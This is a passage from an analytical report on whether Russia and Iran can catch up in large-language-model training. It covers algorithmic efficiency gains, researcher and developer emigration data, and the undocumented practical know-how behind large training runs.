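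Gundlach and colleagues then compared designs at different sizes. Language models before 2017 were often LSTMs, networks that read text one word after another. The Transformer, which underlies today's large language models, replaced them. As compute C grew, the avoidable part of the prediction error shrank as follows:

Transformer: error ∝ C^(−0.093)
LSTM: error ∝ C^(−0.067)

Because the exponents differ slightly, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with compute C. The Transformer's advantage grows 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute. In the experiments it was 7.9-fold at a loose error target and 29-fold at a stricter one. Extrapolated to a typical large training run of 2023, with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, it reaches 352-fold. A better balance between parameters and training text, which DeepMind published in 2022 as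 the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, multiplies the gain by another 3.7 at that size. The remaining changes bring the total to 3,360-fold, of which the Transformer and the Chinchilla balance account for 88% on a logarithmic scale.

This total is very uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth as many as the largest K2-Horizon model, and the final runs took three days on eight old Nvidia V100 chips. The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI calls it heroic. Changing the gap between the exponents by a quarter gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even if the fit stays anchored to the measured data. The experiments also leave out post-training and do not test better data. The finding that large runs gained more than small ones is more reliable than any particular factor.

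For very small training runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods improved perhaps 20-fold in a decade, more slowly than hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* interprets the results as 1.5-fold progress a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. A state with a flat budget that is 13 times too small catches up in 2.8 years at the faster rate and 6.4 years at the slower one. National programs use far more compute than these experiments did. The GigaChat base model took up to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the largest run in the extrapolation, so the faster rate is the better guide for Russia. Programs that can train only tiny models may progress at the slower rate.

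Both big inventions are also public, and a team that trains Transformers today already benefits from them, so they do not put Russian or Iranian developers at a disadvantage now. But they may make past progress a poor guide to future progress. A series of ever larger Transformers appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, even if nobody invents anything, but it shows no yearly improvement when compared with an ordinary Transformer. A state that already uses Transformers therefore needs new inventions to reduce its compute requirements further.

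If the next major invention works like the Transformer, the leader would gain 2.4 times as much from it as a state with a tenth of the leader's compute. At g = 3 and with a flat budget, that would add about 0.8 years to the state's wait, even if it learned of the invention immediately.

Better data may help small programs more than better model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using combinations of public model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer collections reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and the newer designs by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, so a team can benefit from good text without the latest design. Patel and Han think that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to absorb mediocre text.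 The collections are free to download, so other programs can easily obtain this part of the leaders' progress, at least for models that work in English. The test questions were also in English.

### How much compute new methods take to invent

A state could also try to invent better methods itself. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute this takes. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute of the experiments reported in each innovation's original publication. The experiments behind the Transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with eight H100 chips.

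Barnett concludes that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow the development of new methods in rival states. That conclusion may be too strong, because publications leave out failed experiments and the list of innovations misses everything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. Many innovations also needed later, larger tests before anyone could rely on them. This matters because, as Gundlach's results suggest, a method whose benefits grow with scale can look unremarkable in a small experiment. The compute used per innovation also grew 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that took negligible compute. If the trend continues, the median in 2028 will be 10²⁴ FLOP, several times the compute of the GigaChat base model.

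Barnett's list of 36 innovations includes none from a Russian or Iranian institution. The innovations come from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Singapore, and companies produced 29 of them. The list reflects what two companies chose to use and cite, so it probably misses some good work from elsewhere. But many of the innovations took little enough compute to be within reach of a modest laboratory, so a shortage of chips alone cannot explain the absence of Russian and Iranian work. Researchers also need colleagues who know which problems are worth solving, and an employer who will try their ideas in a real model.

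Chips matter more for learning to run large clusters. A quarter of the innovations took almost no computation, but some of these still required many machines at once. For example, a 2021 method for dividing a model among chips was tested on hardware as powerful as about 480 H100s. Engineers anywhere can read about the method, but they cannot practise it on eight chips. Export controls can therefore delay a state in two ways, by limiting its compute and by keeping its engineers from learning to use a large cluster well. A compute-based forecast that treats k as fixed includes only the first delay.

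## Counts of researchers and engineers leaving Russia and Iran

The engineers who can use a government's AI chips may leave the country within days. Hundreds of thousands of Russians emigrated after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and Iran has been losing graduates for decades. Neither country's official statistics show how many of these people could train a language model. Researchers have instead counted broader groups whose moves can be traced, such as programmers with public profiles and scientists whose papers name their employer.

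### Software developers on GitHub

The most useful count of Russian engineers comes from GitHub, the largest website for publishing code and collaborating on it. Wachs (2022), in *Digital Traces of Brain Drain*, started with a census of about 1.1 million people who had each made at least 100 contributions to public projects in 2019 and 2020. In February 2021, 15,543 of them listed a location in Russia on their profiles. Wachs checked the same profiles again in June and November 2022, along with those of developers in Belarus, Ukraine and ten other countries in the region.

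| Location in February 2021 | Developers | New country by November 2022 | No valid location | Profile deleted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 15,543 | 11.1% | 13.2% | 3.5% | 27.8% |
| Belarus | 2,343 | 16.8% | 8.8% | 4.1% | 29.7% |
| Ukraine | 6,939 | 4.2% | 2.7% | 3.9% | 10.8% |
| Ten comparison countries | 19,808 | 2.8% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 7.8% |

About 1,700 developers had moved from Russia to another country, a rate four times that of the comparison countries. Developers who hid their location are harder to interpret, since some may have left without settling anywhere, while others may have stayed and hidden a Moscow address because it puts off foreign clients. Wachs therefore gives a wide range for the share of developers who left Russia and Belarus, from 11% to 30%.

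Some of these people would have moved without a war. Subtracting the rates in the comparison countries gives a loss of about 8% of the Russian developers, or 1,300 people, assuming that nobody who hid their location or deleted their profile left. If all of the excess in those two groups also left, the loss would be 20%, or 3,100 people. Wachs cites a Russian government estimate that up to 10% of IT specialists had left by December 2022.

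The timing suggests that the war caused the departures. Between June and November 2022, a period that includes Russia's partial mobilisation in September, the share of Russian developers listing a new country rose from 7.4% to 11.1%, while in the comparison countries it rose from 2.3% to 2.8%. Among more than 28,000 developers outside Russia, Wachs found only 28 who moved there.

Those who left had been more productive, averaging 418 contributions over the two years before the census, against 301 for those who still listed a Russian address. The medians are closer, at 204 and 171, so a minority of very active people accounts for much of the difference. The leavers were 11.1% of the developers and had made 14% of the contributions.

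The developers who left had also been better connected. Wachs linked two developers if both had contributed to the same project. Leavers averaged 3.6 links, and those who stayed averaged 1.4. Wachs then removed all the leavers, measured how far the network broke into separate pieces, and compared this with 1,000 trials that each removed the same number of randomly chosen developers. Removing the leavers broke up the network much more, 5.6 standard deviations above the average of the random trials. Two people can contribute to the same project without working together, but the result was similar when Wachs used only projects with ten or fewer contributors.

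Foreign contacts matter more for a program that has to learn methods from elsewhere. Before the war, 43% of the leavers had worked on projects with developers abroad, compared with 24% of those who stayed. The leavers accounted for a fifth of all Russian developers' links to other countries. If new methods spread mainly through people, as Pilz and colleagues argue, Russia lost some of its access to new methods when these programmers left. Wachs doubts that many of them will pass what they learn back to Russia, because they left because of the war and their most common destination is the United States.

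The GitHub data have two large weaknesses for forecasting AI. They cover every kind of programming, not just AI, and they miss engineers who work only on private code, as many people at Sber and Yandex presumably do. Employers also don't lose every engineer who moves abroad, since someone who moves to Belgrade can keep working for a company in Moscow, at least until the company or the state forbids it.

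### Scientists who changed employers

Journalists at Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile, compared staff lists from before and after the invasion at leading universities in Moscow and St Petersburg. By August 2023, they had identified 270 academics who had left, 195 of them Russian scientists (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2023). The Higher School of Economics (HSE), a large Moscow university with a strong computer science faculty, had lost 160, and Skoltech, a smaller technical university near Moscow, had lost 32. A list of named people contains few false cases, but this one misses everyone at institutions the journalists did not check.

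The newspaper's later and better-known figure is at least 2,500 scientists. It is based on ORCID, an international register where researchers list their employers. In October 2023 the register had about 130,000 people at Russian institutions. The journalists found just over 600 who had moved to a job abroad since 2022, and raised this to 1,600 because researchers often take up to a year to update their profiles. They then added 900 less certain cases, such as people who had deleted a Russian job or listed a new country without an employer. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Haemorrhaging brains* calls the total conservative, although only about a quarter of it is observed moves.

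The true number could still be higher, because only 20–30% of researchers at HSE and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology have an ORCID profile. Universities created many of the profiles in bulk, so some owners may never update them. The method also misses students who leave straight after their degree, because they had no job in Russia to leave. Scientists told the newspaper that the best graduates increasingly do this, which is a serious loss in a young field such as AI.

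In this count, the share of job-changing researchers who went abroad seems to have tripled, from 10% to 30%. The Moscow Times (2024) misreported this as 30% of all Russian scholars with an ORCID profile leaving in 2022. That would be about 39,000 people, which is incompatible with the 600 moves observed.

HSE's own estimate comes from Lovakov (2025), *The impact of Russia-Ukraine conflict on international migration of Russian‐affiliated researchers*, which assigned each researcher in the Scopus database to the country that appeared most often on their papers and counted a change of country as a move. From 2022 to 2024, Russia lost a net 0.8% or so of its active researchers a year. Computer science, physics and mathematics were among the most affected fields.

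A 2021 study of publications from 1996 to 2020, described in Research Professional News' *Early evidence indicates a significant increase in the number of researchers*, found that researchers arriving in Russia had roughly matched or outnumbered those leaving since 2009. The 0.8% therefore reflects fewer arrivals as well as more departures than before the war. Novaya Gazeta also found that foreigners' share of the scholars working in Russia fell from 7% in 2021 to 2% in 2023, according to The Moscow Times.

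Three years at 0.8% a year is a loss of about 2.4%, far below the 8–20% in the GitHub data. Part of the difference is due to publication delay, since a scientist who moves may keep publishing work done in Russia for a year or two. Programmers can also move more easily, because many can work from home in their old job or a new one, while a scientist usually needs a post and sometimes a laboratory. Companies train most large models, so the GitHub range is probably the better guide to the share of people Russia's AI developers lost.

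*Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026) used OpenAlex, an open index of scientific papers, with records of 887,624 scholars in Russia between 2000 and 2023, and found significant emigration after both 2014 and 2022. Its comparison of leavers and stayers covers only people who had published in Russia before 2014, so it misses anyone who began later, including much of the generation that works on large language models. As written, its definition of a leaver also requires every publication since 2014 to carry a foreign address, which would exclude a scientist who published from Moscow in 2019 and left in 2022.

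Official statistics, by contrast, show little loss. HSE ISSEK, the university's statistics institute, reports 338,900 researchers in Russia in 2023, only 0.5% fewer than in 2022. The state statistics service recorded 188 more people with advanced research degrees arriving than leaving in 2022, and 324 more in 2023. Such migration statistics may miss people who leave without cancelling their registered residence. The number of researchers is also a poor guide to who left, because it stays the same when an institute replaces an experienced scientist with a beginner.

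The history of that workforce shows the same problem. HSE data quoted by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, put the loss at 40,500 researchers since 2015, but only 1,800 of those since 2021. The decline slowed from more than 6,000 a year to about 900 just as emigration rose. Retirement, budgets and hiring affect this total much more than emigration does.

### How many came back

Russian officials say that most of those who left in the first panic have returned, and the president of the Russian Academy of Sciences has said the same of scientists. Goble (2025), in *Russian Scholars Emigrating at Rate as High as in First Post-Soviet Years*, contrasts the academy president's claim with the HSE estimate. Goble reports that HSE found departures have slowed considerably since 2022, but that Russia has not won back its leading scholars.

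The best evidence on returns is OutRush, a survey of about 8,500 Russian emigrants in more than 100 countries between summer 2023 and 2024. Over the year, 8% went home and another 5% planned to return soon, according to Mironenko's article *Are Russia's war emigrants heading home?* in the independent business outlet The Bell. Analysts and newspapers had put the share of returnees at 15–45%.

The two sets of figures may conflict less than they appear to. OutRush measured returns over a single year, which began after people who fled the mobilisation of autumn 2022 had already had months to return. If 8% returned every year, 28% of the original emigrants would be back after four years. Returnees may also be less willing to answer an emigrant survey, in which case 8% is too low. The survey's organisers still expect little change in the overall number abroad, because roughly as many people leave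 Russia each year as return.

Of the respondents, 43% worked in technology. In July 2024, The Bell's lowest estimate of the number of people who had left since 2022 and not returned was about 650,000. The product of the two figures, 280,000, is not a safe estimate of how many technology workers left, because the respondents were not a random sample of emigrants and "tech" can include anyone from a tester to a sales manager.

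OutRush does help answer another question that the GitHub data left open, whether developers who moved to nearby countries would later return to Russia. Nearly a quarter of the developers Wachs located abroad were in Georgia, Armenia, Turkey, Kazakhstan or Montenegro. Between 33% and 58% of the emigrants surveyed in these countries later left them, but many went to a third country, most often Serbia. In Western countries such as Germany and the United States, only about 1% were thinking of leaving. Russian employers have probably permanently lost the engineers who reached those Western countries, but they still have some chance of recruiting the others. Among people who returned, 34% said they had been unable to find a good job abroad.

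### The division of Yandex

A few departures can matter a lot if the people leave together. The Dutch holding company Yandex N.V. owned the Russian company Yandex until July 2024, when it completed the sale of the Russian business to a group of Russian investors. It kept several businesses outside Russia with about 1,300 employees, renamed itself Nebius Group and resumed trading on Nasdaq that October.

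Nebius rents out computing clusters for AI and runs a large data centre in Finland. Toloka, another business it kept, organises people who label data and grade models' answers. In the split, the Russian company therefore lost engineers with two of the skills a large training program needs: keeping thousands of chips working together and producing data for post-training. It kept the search engine, the YandexGPT models and most of the staff.

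Even if all 1,300 employees had been recent emigrants, they would be only 0.2% of The Bell's figure of 650,000. But they had worked as a group and could continue to do so abroad, with better access to chips than in Moscow. A Russian competitor that hired 1,300 programmers one by one would not get a team with that shared experience. Russia still kept some of Yandex's know-how, because the teams that stayed had worked on the same systems, and the company has continued to release models.

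### Papers at AI conferences

AI researchers publish their most important work at a few conferences, so authorship there is the most specific public measure of a country's AI talent. The HSE Scientometrics Center counted papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten top conferences in fields including machine learning, computer vision and language processing. Russian organisations contributed 560 papers, which put Russia 20th in the world and third in BRICS, behind China and India (Устаров, 2026, *Россия вошла в тройку стран БРИКС по числу исследований в сфере ИИ*).

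That is about 93 papers a year across ten conferences, while NeurIPS, the largest of them, accepted more than 4,000 in 2024. However, the average Russian paper attracted more international citations than the average Indian one. Russian groups are strongest in computer vision and speech, and less competitive in natural language processing, where a language-model program would want strength, according to Белый (2026), in *Технологии речи и компьютерное зрение стали передовыми отраслями ИИ-науки в РФ*. HSE also lists optimisation and the mathematics of machine learning as core Russian strengths, and both are useful for training models of any kind.

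The work is concentrated in a few places. Skoltech (2026) reports that its researchers account for about 20% of Russia's contribution to these conferences and wrote more than 300 papers at this level from 2020 to 2026. That would be more than half of 560, not 20%, although Skoltech's count covers an extra year. The HSE study may divide credit for each paper among the authors' institutions, so that Skoltech gets only a fraction of each joint paper. Because one institute contributes so much, the departure of a few research groups could noticeably lower the national figure. Skoltech had already lost 32 academics by August 2023.

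A six-year total cannot show whether output fell after the invasion. Yearly figures exist for science as a whole. Russia's share of the papers in Scopus dropped from 3.9% to 3% in 2022, according to Re: Russia's *Chronicles of Devastation* (2024). This drop does not measure the share of scientists who left because, according to the same review, such data combine the effects of relocation and isolation.

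Russia's count of conference papers can fall whether researchers leave or stay. If a researcher in Moscow takes a job in Zurich, her papers count for Switzerland and Russia loses her skills. If she stays but her German co-authors stop working with her, or she cannot get a visa or pay the conference fee, her papers disappear from the count even though she is still available to a state program. She might also join a company that keeps its methods secret, in which case the Russian total falls while the country's ability to build models may improve.

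Some researchers also hide their connection to Russia. In the ORCID data, Novaya Gazeta Europe found several dozen who had deleted references to work they did there after 2021. In *US Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Vladimirov and Sheresheva attribute part of Russia's low position in AI research to limits on publishing abroad. This explanation is plausible, though both work at Moscow State University and so have some stake in it.

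Future counts may err in the other direction. In February 2025 Russia's economy ministry approved a method for calculating an official indicator, the number of papers by Russian authors at top AI conferences and in leading journals. *Конференции А*, a page for researchers at St Petersburg Polytechnic University, lists the conferences that qualify. Once universities have a reason to raise this number, they can do so without gaining researchers, by adding Russian affiliations to joint papers or choosing topics that reviewers like. Separating emigration from exclusion would require following individual authors from year to year and checking where those who stopped publishing now work.

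### Iran's long emigration

*Migration and Brain Drain from Iran* (Azadi, Mirramezani and Mesgaran, 2020), a study for Stanford University's Iran 2040 project, estimated that the number of people born in Iran and living abroad grew from about half a million before the 1979 revolution to 3.1 million in 2019, or from 1.3% to 3.8% of the country's population. About 130,000 Iranians were studying abroad, and the share returning home afterwards had fallen from more than 90% in 1979 to less than 10%.

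The study also estimated that around 110,000 Iranian scholars were at foreign institutions, about a third of the number working in similar positions in Iran, so roughly a quarter of all Iranian scholars were abroad. At its current loss of 0.8% a year, Russia would take about 36 years to reach that share, even if it replaced no one who left. Russia's loss came as a sudden shock, while Iran has lost a large part of every new generation, including the people who would by now be running its laboratories.

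AI researchers seem to follow the same pattern. The *Global AI Talent Tracker* (2020), by the Chicago research group MacroPolo, traced the careers of researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019. About 3% had taken their first degree in Iran, which placed it among the leading countries of origin, but it was not among the main countries where these researchers worked. Iranian universities can evidently produce people capable of frontier research, but the country has difficulty keeping them.

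Iran looks stronger in a wide count of journal articles. Vladimirov and Sheresheva find that it has notable positions in natural language processing, machine learning, AI algorithms and hardware accelerators, while Russia ranks comparatively low. The HSE study counts papers at ten selective conferences, and if it covers the current members of BRICS, which Iran joined in 2024, Iran had fewer papers than Russia's 560. The conference papers are closer to what a training program needs, though sanctions and visa refusals keep both Iranians and Russians away from conferences.

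Entry restrictions abroad can also keep people at home. In June 2025 the United States suspended entry for most Iranian citizens, including students, closing the most important destination for ambitious computer scientists. This may slow emigration to America, but it doesn't make Iran more attractive, and Canada and European countries remain open to some applicants.

All of these counts predate the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. War gives educated people a strong reason to leave, but it can also close airports and consulates and drain the savings they would need. Wachs could detect the flow of Russian developers within months of the invasion of Ukraine by using a list of names from the previous year. A similar list of Iranian programmers from before February 2026 would allow the same comparison and be more informative than surveys of how many people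 say they want to leave.

### The people who remain

Russia and Iran still train many talented people. In 2021, Russia had far more active GitHub developers per head than its income would predict, which Wachs links to a strong tradition of technical education. Both countries also have long-established systems for finding gifted school students and preparing them for international olympiads in mathematics and programming. Winners often go on to computer science, but foreign universities most want to admit these same students, so the training that supplies a national program also helps its best students emigrate.

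Russian researchers continue to work on problems close to model training. HSE University's *Speed, Precision, and Self-Correction* describes papers by the university's researchers at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, several of which the organisers selected as Spotlight papers. One paper generalises Muon, a recent method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. These publications don't establish whether any of the researchers would join a state program or be allowed to test their ideas on a large cluster.

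Governments usually respond to emigration by promising more graduates. Russia's national AI strategy, revised in February 2024, sets a target of at least 15,500 university graduates a year in AI by 2030, up from about 3,000 in 2022. Iran's plan for 600,000 AI experts by early 2031 is far more ambitious, and the country can only meet it by counting people who use AI tools as well as those who build models. Meeting either target would do little for a training run in the next two or three years. A new graduate can clean data or write tests fairly soon, but needs to work on several training runs before leading one, and there are few to join.

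The Russian government has also offered IT workers and companies tax breaks to stay. These can persuade a programmer who is undecided between Moscow and Yerevan to stay, but they are less likely to sway someone who left because of the war or the draft, the main motives among emigrants in the OutRush survey. Only 54% of the respondents would consider returning at all, even if the war ended or the government changed.

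### What the counts mean for a training team

As a rough estimate from the catch-up formula, an average loss of staff would cause only a short delay. Suppose a Russian developer lost 14% of its working capacity, the share of GitHub contributions made by people who left, and needed proportionally more compute to get the same result. Then k would be 1 / 0.86, or 1.16. If required compute fell threefold a year and the budget stayed flat, this would add about seven weeks to the wait. A 20% loss would add two and a half months. Under the same assumptions, the differences in developer efficiency that Mertens and colleagues measured correspond to delays of 0.8 to 3.7 years.

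Emigration could therefore cause a long delay only if the people who left were ones the remaining staff could not replace. Pre-training teams are small enough that this could happen. If each of the three people credited with GigaChat's pre-training had an 11.1% chance of leaving, as Russian developers on GitHub did, the chance of losing at least one would be 30%. At the comparison countries' rate of 2.8%, it would be 8%. These figures assume that people decide independently, but colleagues often follow one another, which makes it more likely both that a team stays intact and that it loses several members at once.

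National totals don't show whether a country has lost the engineers it needs to train large models. It could lose 100,000 programmers and keep every engineer who has led a large training run, or lose only thirty people and have nobody left who knows why the last run failed. The credits in *GigaChat Family* show that Russia still had a team able to train a model from scratch in 2025, three years after the invasion. They don't show who would have been on that team without the war, or whether its members had to learn the work again after others left.

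An analyst could compare the names credited on a developer's models before and after 2022 to help establish who stayed, who left and where they went. This may be possible for Sber, whose researchers publish under their own names. Yandex and most Iranian developers disclose too little for such a comparison.

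## Training records and the know-how they leave out

An engineer who emigrates leaves behind code, notes and published papers. The employer's loss depends on how much of the engineer's know-how those records leave out. Sociologists studied this problem in physics long before large language models existed.

### Lasers and bombs

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how the skill reached Britain, using interviews with members of seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. Collins found nobody who had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or had taken someone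 on from another laboratory.

Competition explains part of this. A member of the Canadian laboratory admitted to publishing enough to prove that the laser worked but never enough for anyone else to build it. However, the builders often did not know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins recalls that people who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laser knew to build a frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. Other details mattered less than the builders thought. One laboratory failed to machine electrodes to the precise shape it believed it needed, while an American group used pieces of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

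In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) apply the same idea to the atomic bomb. They argue that if states stopped designing nuclear weapons and trained no successors, the skill would die with the last designers, and anyone who later wanted a bomb would have to partly reinvent it. Their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* describes the Soviet case. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists set out to copy it with Stalin's full support, yet they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original.

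Those four years overstate the effect of missing know-how, because the Soviet Union also had to produce the plutonium. Britain's experience also complicates the argument, because its copy of the American bomb took longer to make than the original, even though several British scientists had worked on the original. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that someone willing to take short cuts could assemble a crude device fairly quickly. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the American "Nth Country Experiment", in which three physicists who knew nothing about weapons designed a bomb from unclassified sources. They did not have to build it, which would have required most of the practical skill.

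AI training would resemble these cases if documents left out something essential, if a competent team needed a lot of time or compute to rediscover it, and if the state could not hire anyone who already knew it. One good reason to doubt the comparison is that much of a training run is software, and a copy of a program includes every detail, even those whose importance its programmers never noticed. A circuit diagram, by contrast, did not show the length of the wire. But the software does not come with a working cluster, and a mistake that appears only at full scale can waste weeks of computation.

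### Hardware failures and restarts

Meta trained the language model OPT-175B on 992 Nvidia A100 chips between November 2021 and January 2022. It later published the on-call engineers' 114-page logbook, partly to show how much human work the run had required, according to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Each time, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines to find the faulty ones, removed them and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. Because more than 100 machines were removed in total, the team estimates that the run also restarted automatically more than 70 times.

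The engineers also dealt with divergence, in which the prediction error climbs and does not come back down. They usually recovered by going back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowering the learning rate, which sets how strongly each step adjusts the parameters. Choosing the copy took judgement, because some already showed signs of the next failure. Some remedies failed. When the team tried a simpler method of adjusting the parameters, the model soon stopped improving, and they switched back.

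Two years later, Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, of which 47 were planned. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the unplanned ones. Because all the chips worked in step, a single failure could stop the entire run, and a single slow chip could delay thousands of others. Some failures produced no error message and left chips waiting indefinitely. Meta's engineers wrote tools that recorded every exchange between chips and identified the likely source of a failure, and made saving and restarting faster.

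| | OPT-175B | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 992 | about 16,000 |
| Period | about 2 months | 54 days |
| Unplanned interruptions | about 105 (hardware only) | 419 |
| Chip-days per interruption | about 570 | about 2,100 |
| Interruptions that needed significant manual work | at least 35 | 3 |
| Share of time spent on useful training | 52–59% | over 90% |

The 52–59% figure is an outside estimate from *OPT-175B*, a reference page on the run. It assumes the chips always ran at the best speed Meta reported, so the true share may be higher. Better hardware explains some of the difference between the two runs, since Llama 3 ran almost four times as many chip-days between interruptions. But Meta also used software and practice to reduce how often people had to step in, from about a third of the OPT failures to fewer than one in a hundred of the Llama 3 interruptions.

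A state whose chips did useful work 55% of the time instead of 90% would need 1.6 times as many chips to finish the same run in the same period. If required compute falls threefold each year and the budget stays flat, this adds about five months to the wait in the catch-up formula. That is a significant delay, but it is shorter than the delays that correspond to the efficiency gaps Mertens and colleagues measured.

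Programs in Russia and Iran are more likely to train on hundreds of chips, or a few thousand, than on 16,000. Smaller clusters fail less often, but the rate varies widely. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's figure of one failure every 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 chips. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week on 480 chips. If that means one failure a week, the rate per chip was only about a tenth of Meta's. The K2 team kept four spare machines ready, swapped one in after each failure and relaunched from the latest saved copy. This method is not secret, but it requires leaving expensive chips idle, which a manager who has never seen a long run may refuse to do.

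The Spanish project described in *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) is probably the closest of these to a state program. Its engineers trained their models on a public supercomputer that had not yet entered regular service. Whenever an error stopped the run, someone had to submit a new job by hand, and once the machine opened to other users, the job had to wait in a queue. A national program that shares a supercomputer with universities would have the same trouble, however good its engineers are.

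Teams seem to learn this part of the work quickly. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) compares two large training runs about a month apart. In the first, the engineers lost a lot of progress whenever they had to go back to a saved copy. Before the second, which trained a 123-billion-parameter model, they arranged to save more often and to stop jobs without losing the latest results. The second run was steadier and wasted less work.

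### Loss spikes

Sudden jumps in prediction error, called loss spikes, are harder to learn from because even experienced teams cannot predict them well. Meta saw few while training Llama 3 and never had to intervene. *K2-V2* (2025), by the team in Abu Dhabi, reports that the vast majority of its spikes came in the first 40% of training, though a severe one appeared at about step 464,000. *K2-Horizon* reports that spikes occurred throughout training for the team's next models, probably because the team kept the learning rate at its peak for most of the run.

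Two of those models, with 3.7 billion and 7 billion parameters, learned from the same collection of text with the same recipe. The engineers had to rewind the smaller one once and the larger one 43 times. One rewind discarded 22,000 steps, or about 440 billion tokens of training. A newcomer with the complete recipe could not have known whether to expect one rewind or 43, and apparently the people who wrote it didn't know either. This missing knowledge differs from tacit knowledge because nobody has it. Every team that trains a large model needs people who can diagnose problems nobody has described.

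DeepSeek's engineers report in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that going back to an earlier copy of the model only postponed the next spike. They traced the spikes to extreme values in the parts of the network that each process only some tokens, and found two remedies. The first capped these values at 10. The second used a slightly older version of the parameters to choose which parts process each token. The second remedy slowed training by about 20%, so the software switched it on only after a spike and off again later.

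The engineers admit that they do not fully understand why either remedy works. One of the laser builders similarly told Collins of having four theories that contradicted one another. But DeepSeek published the remedies, so another team can add the cap with a few lines of code without fully understanding why it works. Sber's engineers worked out their own stability fixes, so not every team depends on published ones.

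### What the public records omit

Hugging Face warns in its guide that published reports "only show what worked". Tunstall, a co-author of the guide, adds in the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. *K2-Horizon* reports 376 loss spikes in the pre-training of its largest model, but 222 of them happened on stretches of training that the team later threw away, so someone who saw only the finished model's loss curve would miss 59% of them.

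Hugging Face's most instructive mistake came from splitting SmolLM3 across several chips. A fault in the random starting values left half of the parameters wrongly set when training began. The prediction error looked normal, and the engineers noticed a problem only because test scores were disappointing compared with those of their previous model, SmolLM2. They could make that comparison because they had saved copies of SmolLM2 at many stages of its training. They found the fault and restarted after 1 trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens.

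That restart used 9% more compute, which adds about a month in the catch-up formula at a threefold yearly fall and a flat budget. If they had missed the fault, Hugging Face's engineers expected to get a model about as good as SmolLM2 for almost twice the cost. A state that missed such a fault in every run would wait about seven months longer. Experience helped here mainly because the team had an earlier model to compare with. A new team has no earlier model, but it can now use someone else's, such as the 380 intermediate copies the K2 Team released of its six models.

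What developers disclose depends on the kind of knowledge.

| Know-how | What a new team can get | What it may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Network design and settings | Detailed values in *DeepSeek-V4*, *K2-Horizon* and the Llama 3 report | Reasons for many choices, and whether they suit other data or chips |
| Pre-training text | 21.6 terabytes of data and the software that produced it from *K2-Horizon* | The text behind DeepSeek's and Meta's models |
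| Failed experiments | The OPT logbook, Hugging Face's guide, logs of 58 K2-Horizon runs | Most of what companies tried and dropped |
| Reinforcement learning | Descriptions of methods, and some complete software | Most companies' tasks, graders and practice environments |

If Hugging Face is right that data selection matters more than anything else, data recipes are the most valuable information that training records leave out. Meta's engineers write that during Llama 3's training they added mathematics, recent web pages and non-English text, and reduced material that turned out to be poor. They do not say how large these changes were or which material was poor. DeepSeek trained the V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens and released the models but not the text. The K2 Team says that open releases disclose data-preparation software less often than any other part of development, and it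 published its own. For the later training stages, the team mostly provides the means to regenerate the data, so others need compute to produce that data before they can train on it.

Failed experiments matter because a later team that has not heard of them may repeat them. *K2-Horizon* reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics, which had worked for the larger models, made the smallest model's answers lose their variety, so the team had to alternate between mathematics and coding. A team that had read only about the larger models might have wasted several runs training a small one on mathematics alone.

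A description is also least helpful for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's engineers explain that they trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then trained a single model to learn from all of them. For tasks without a clear right answer, the model graded attempts against written criteria. Readers learn the method but don't get the tasks, the criteria or the isolated computers on which the models practised, and building these takes people who know the subject.

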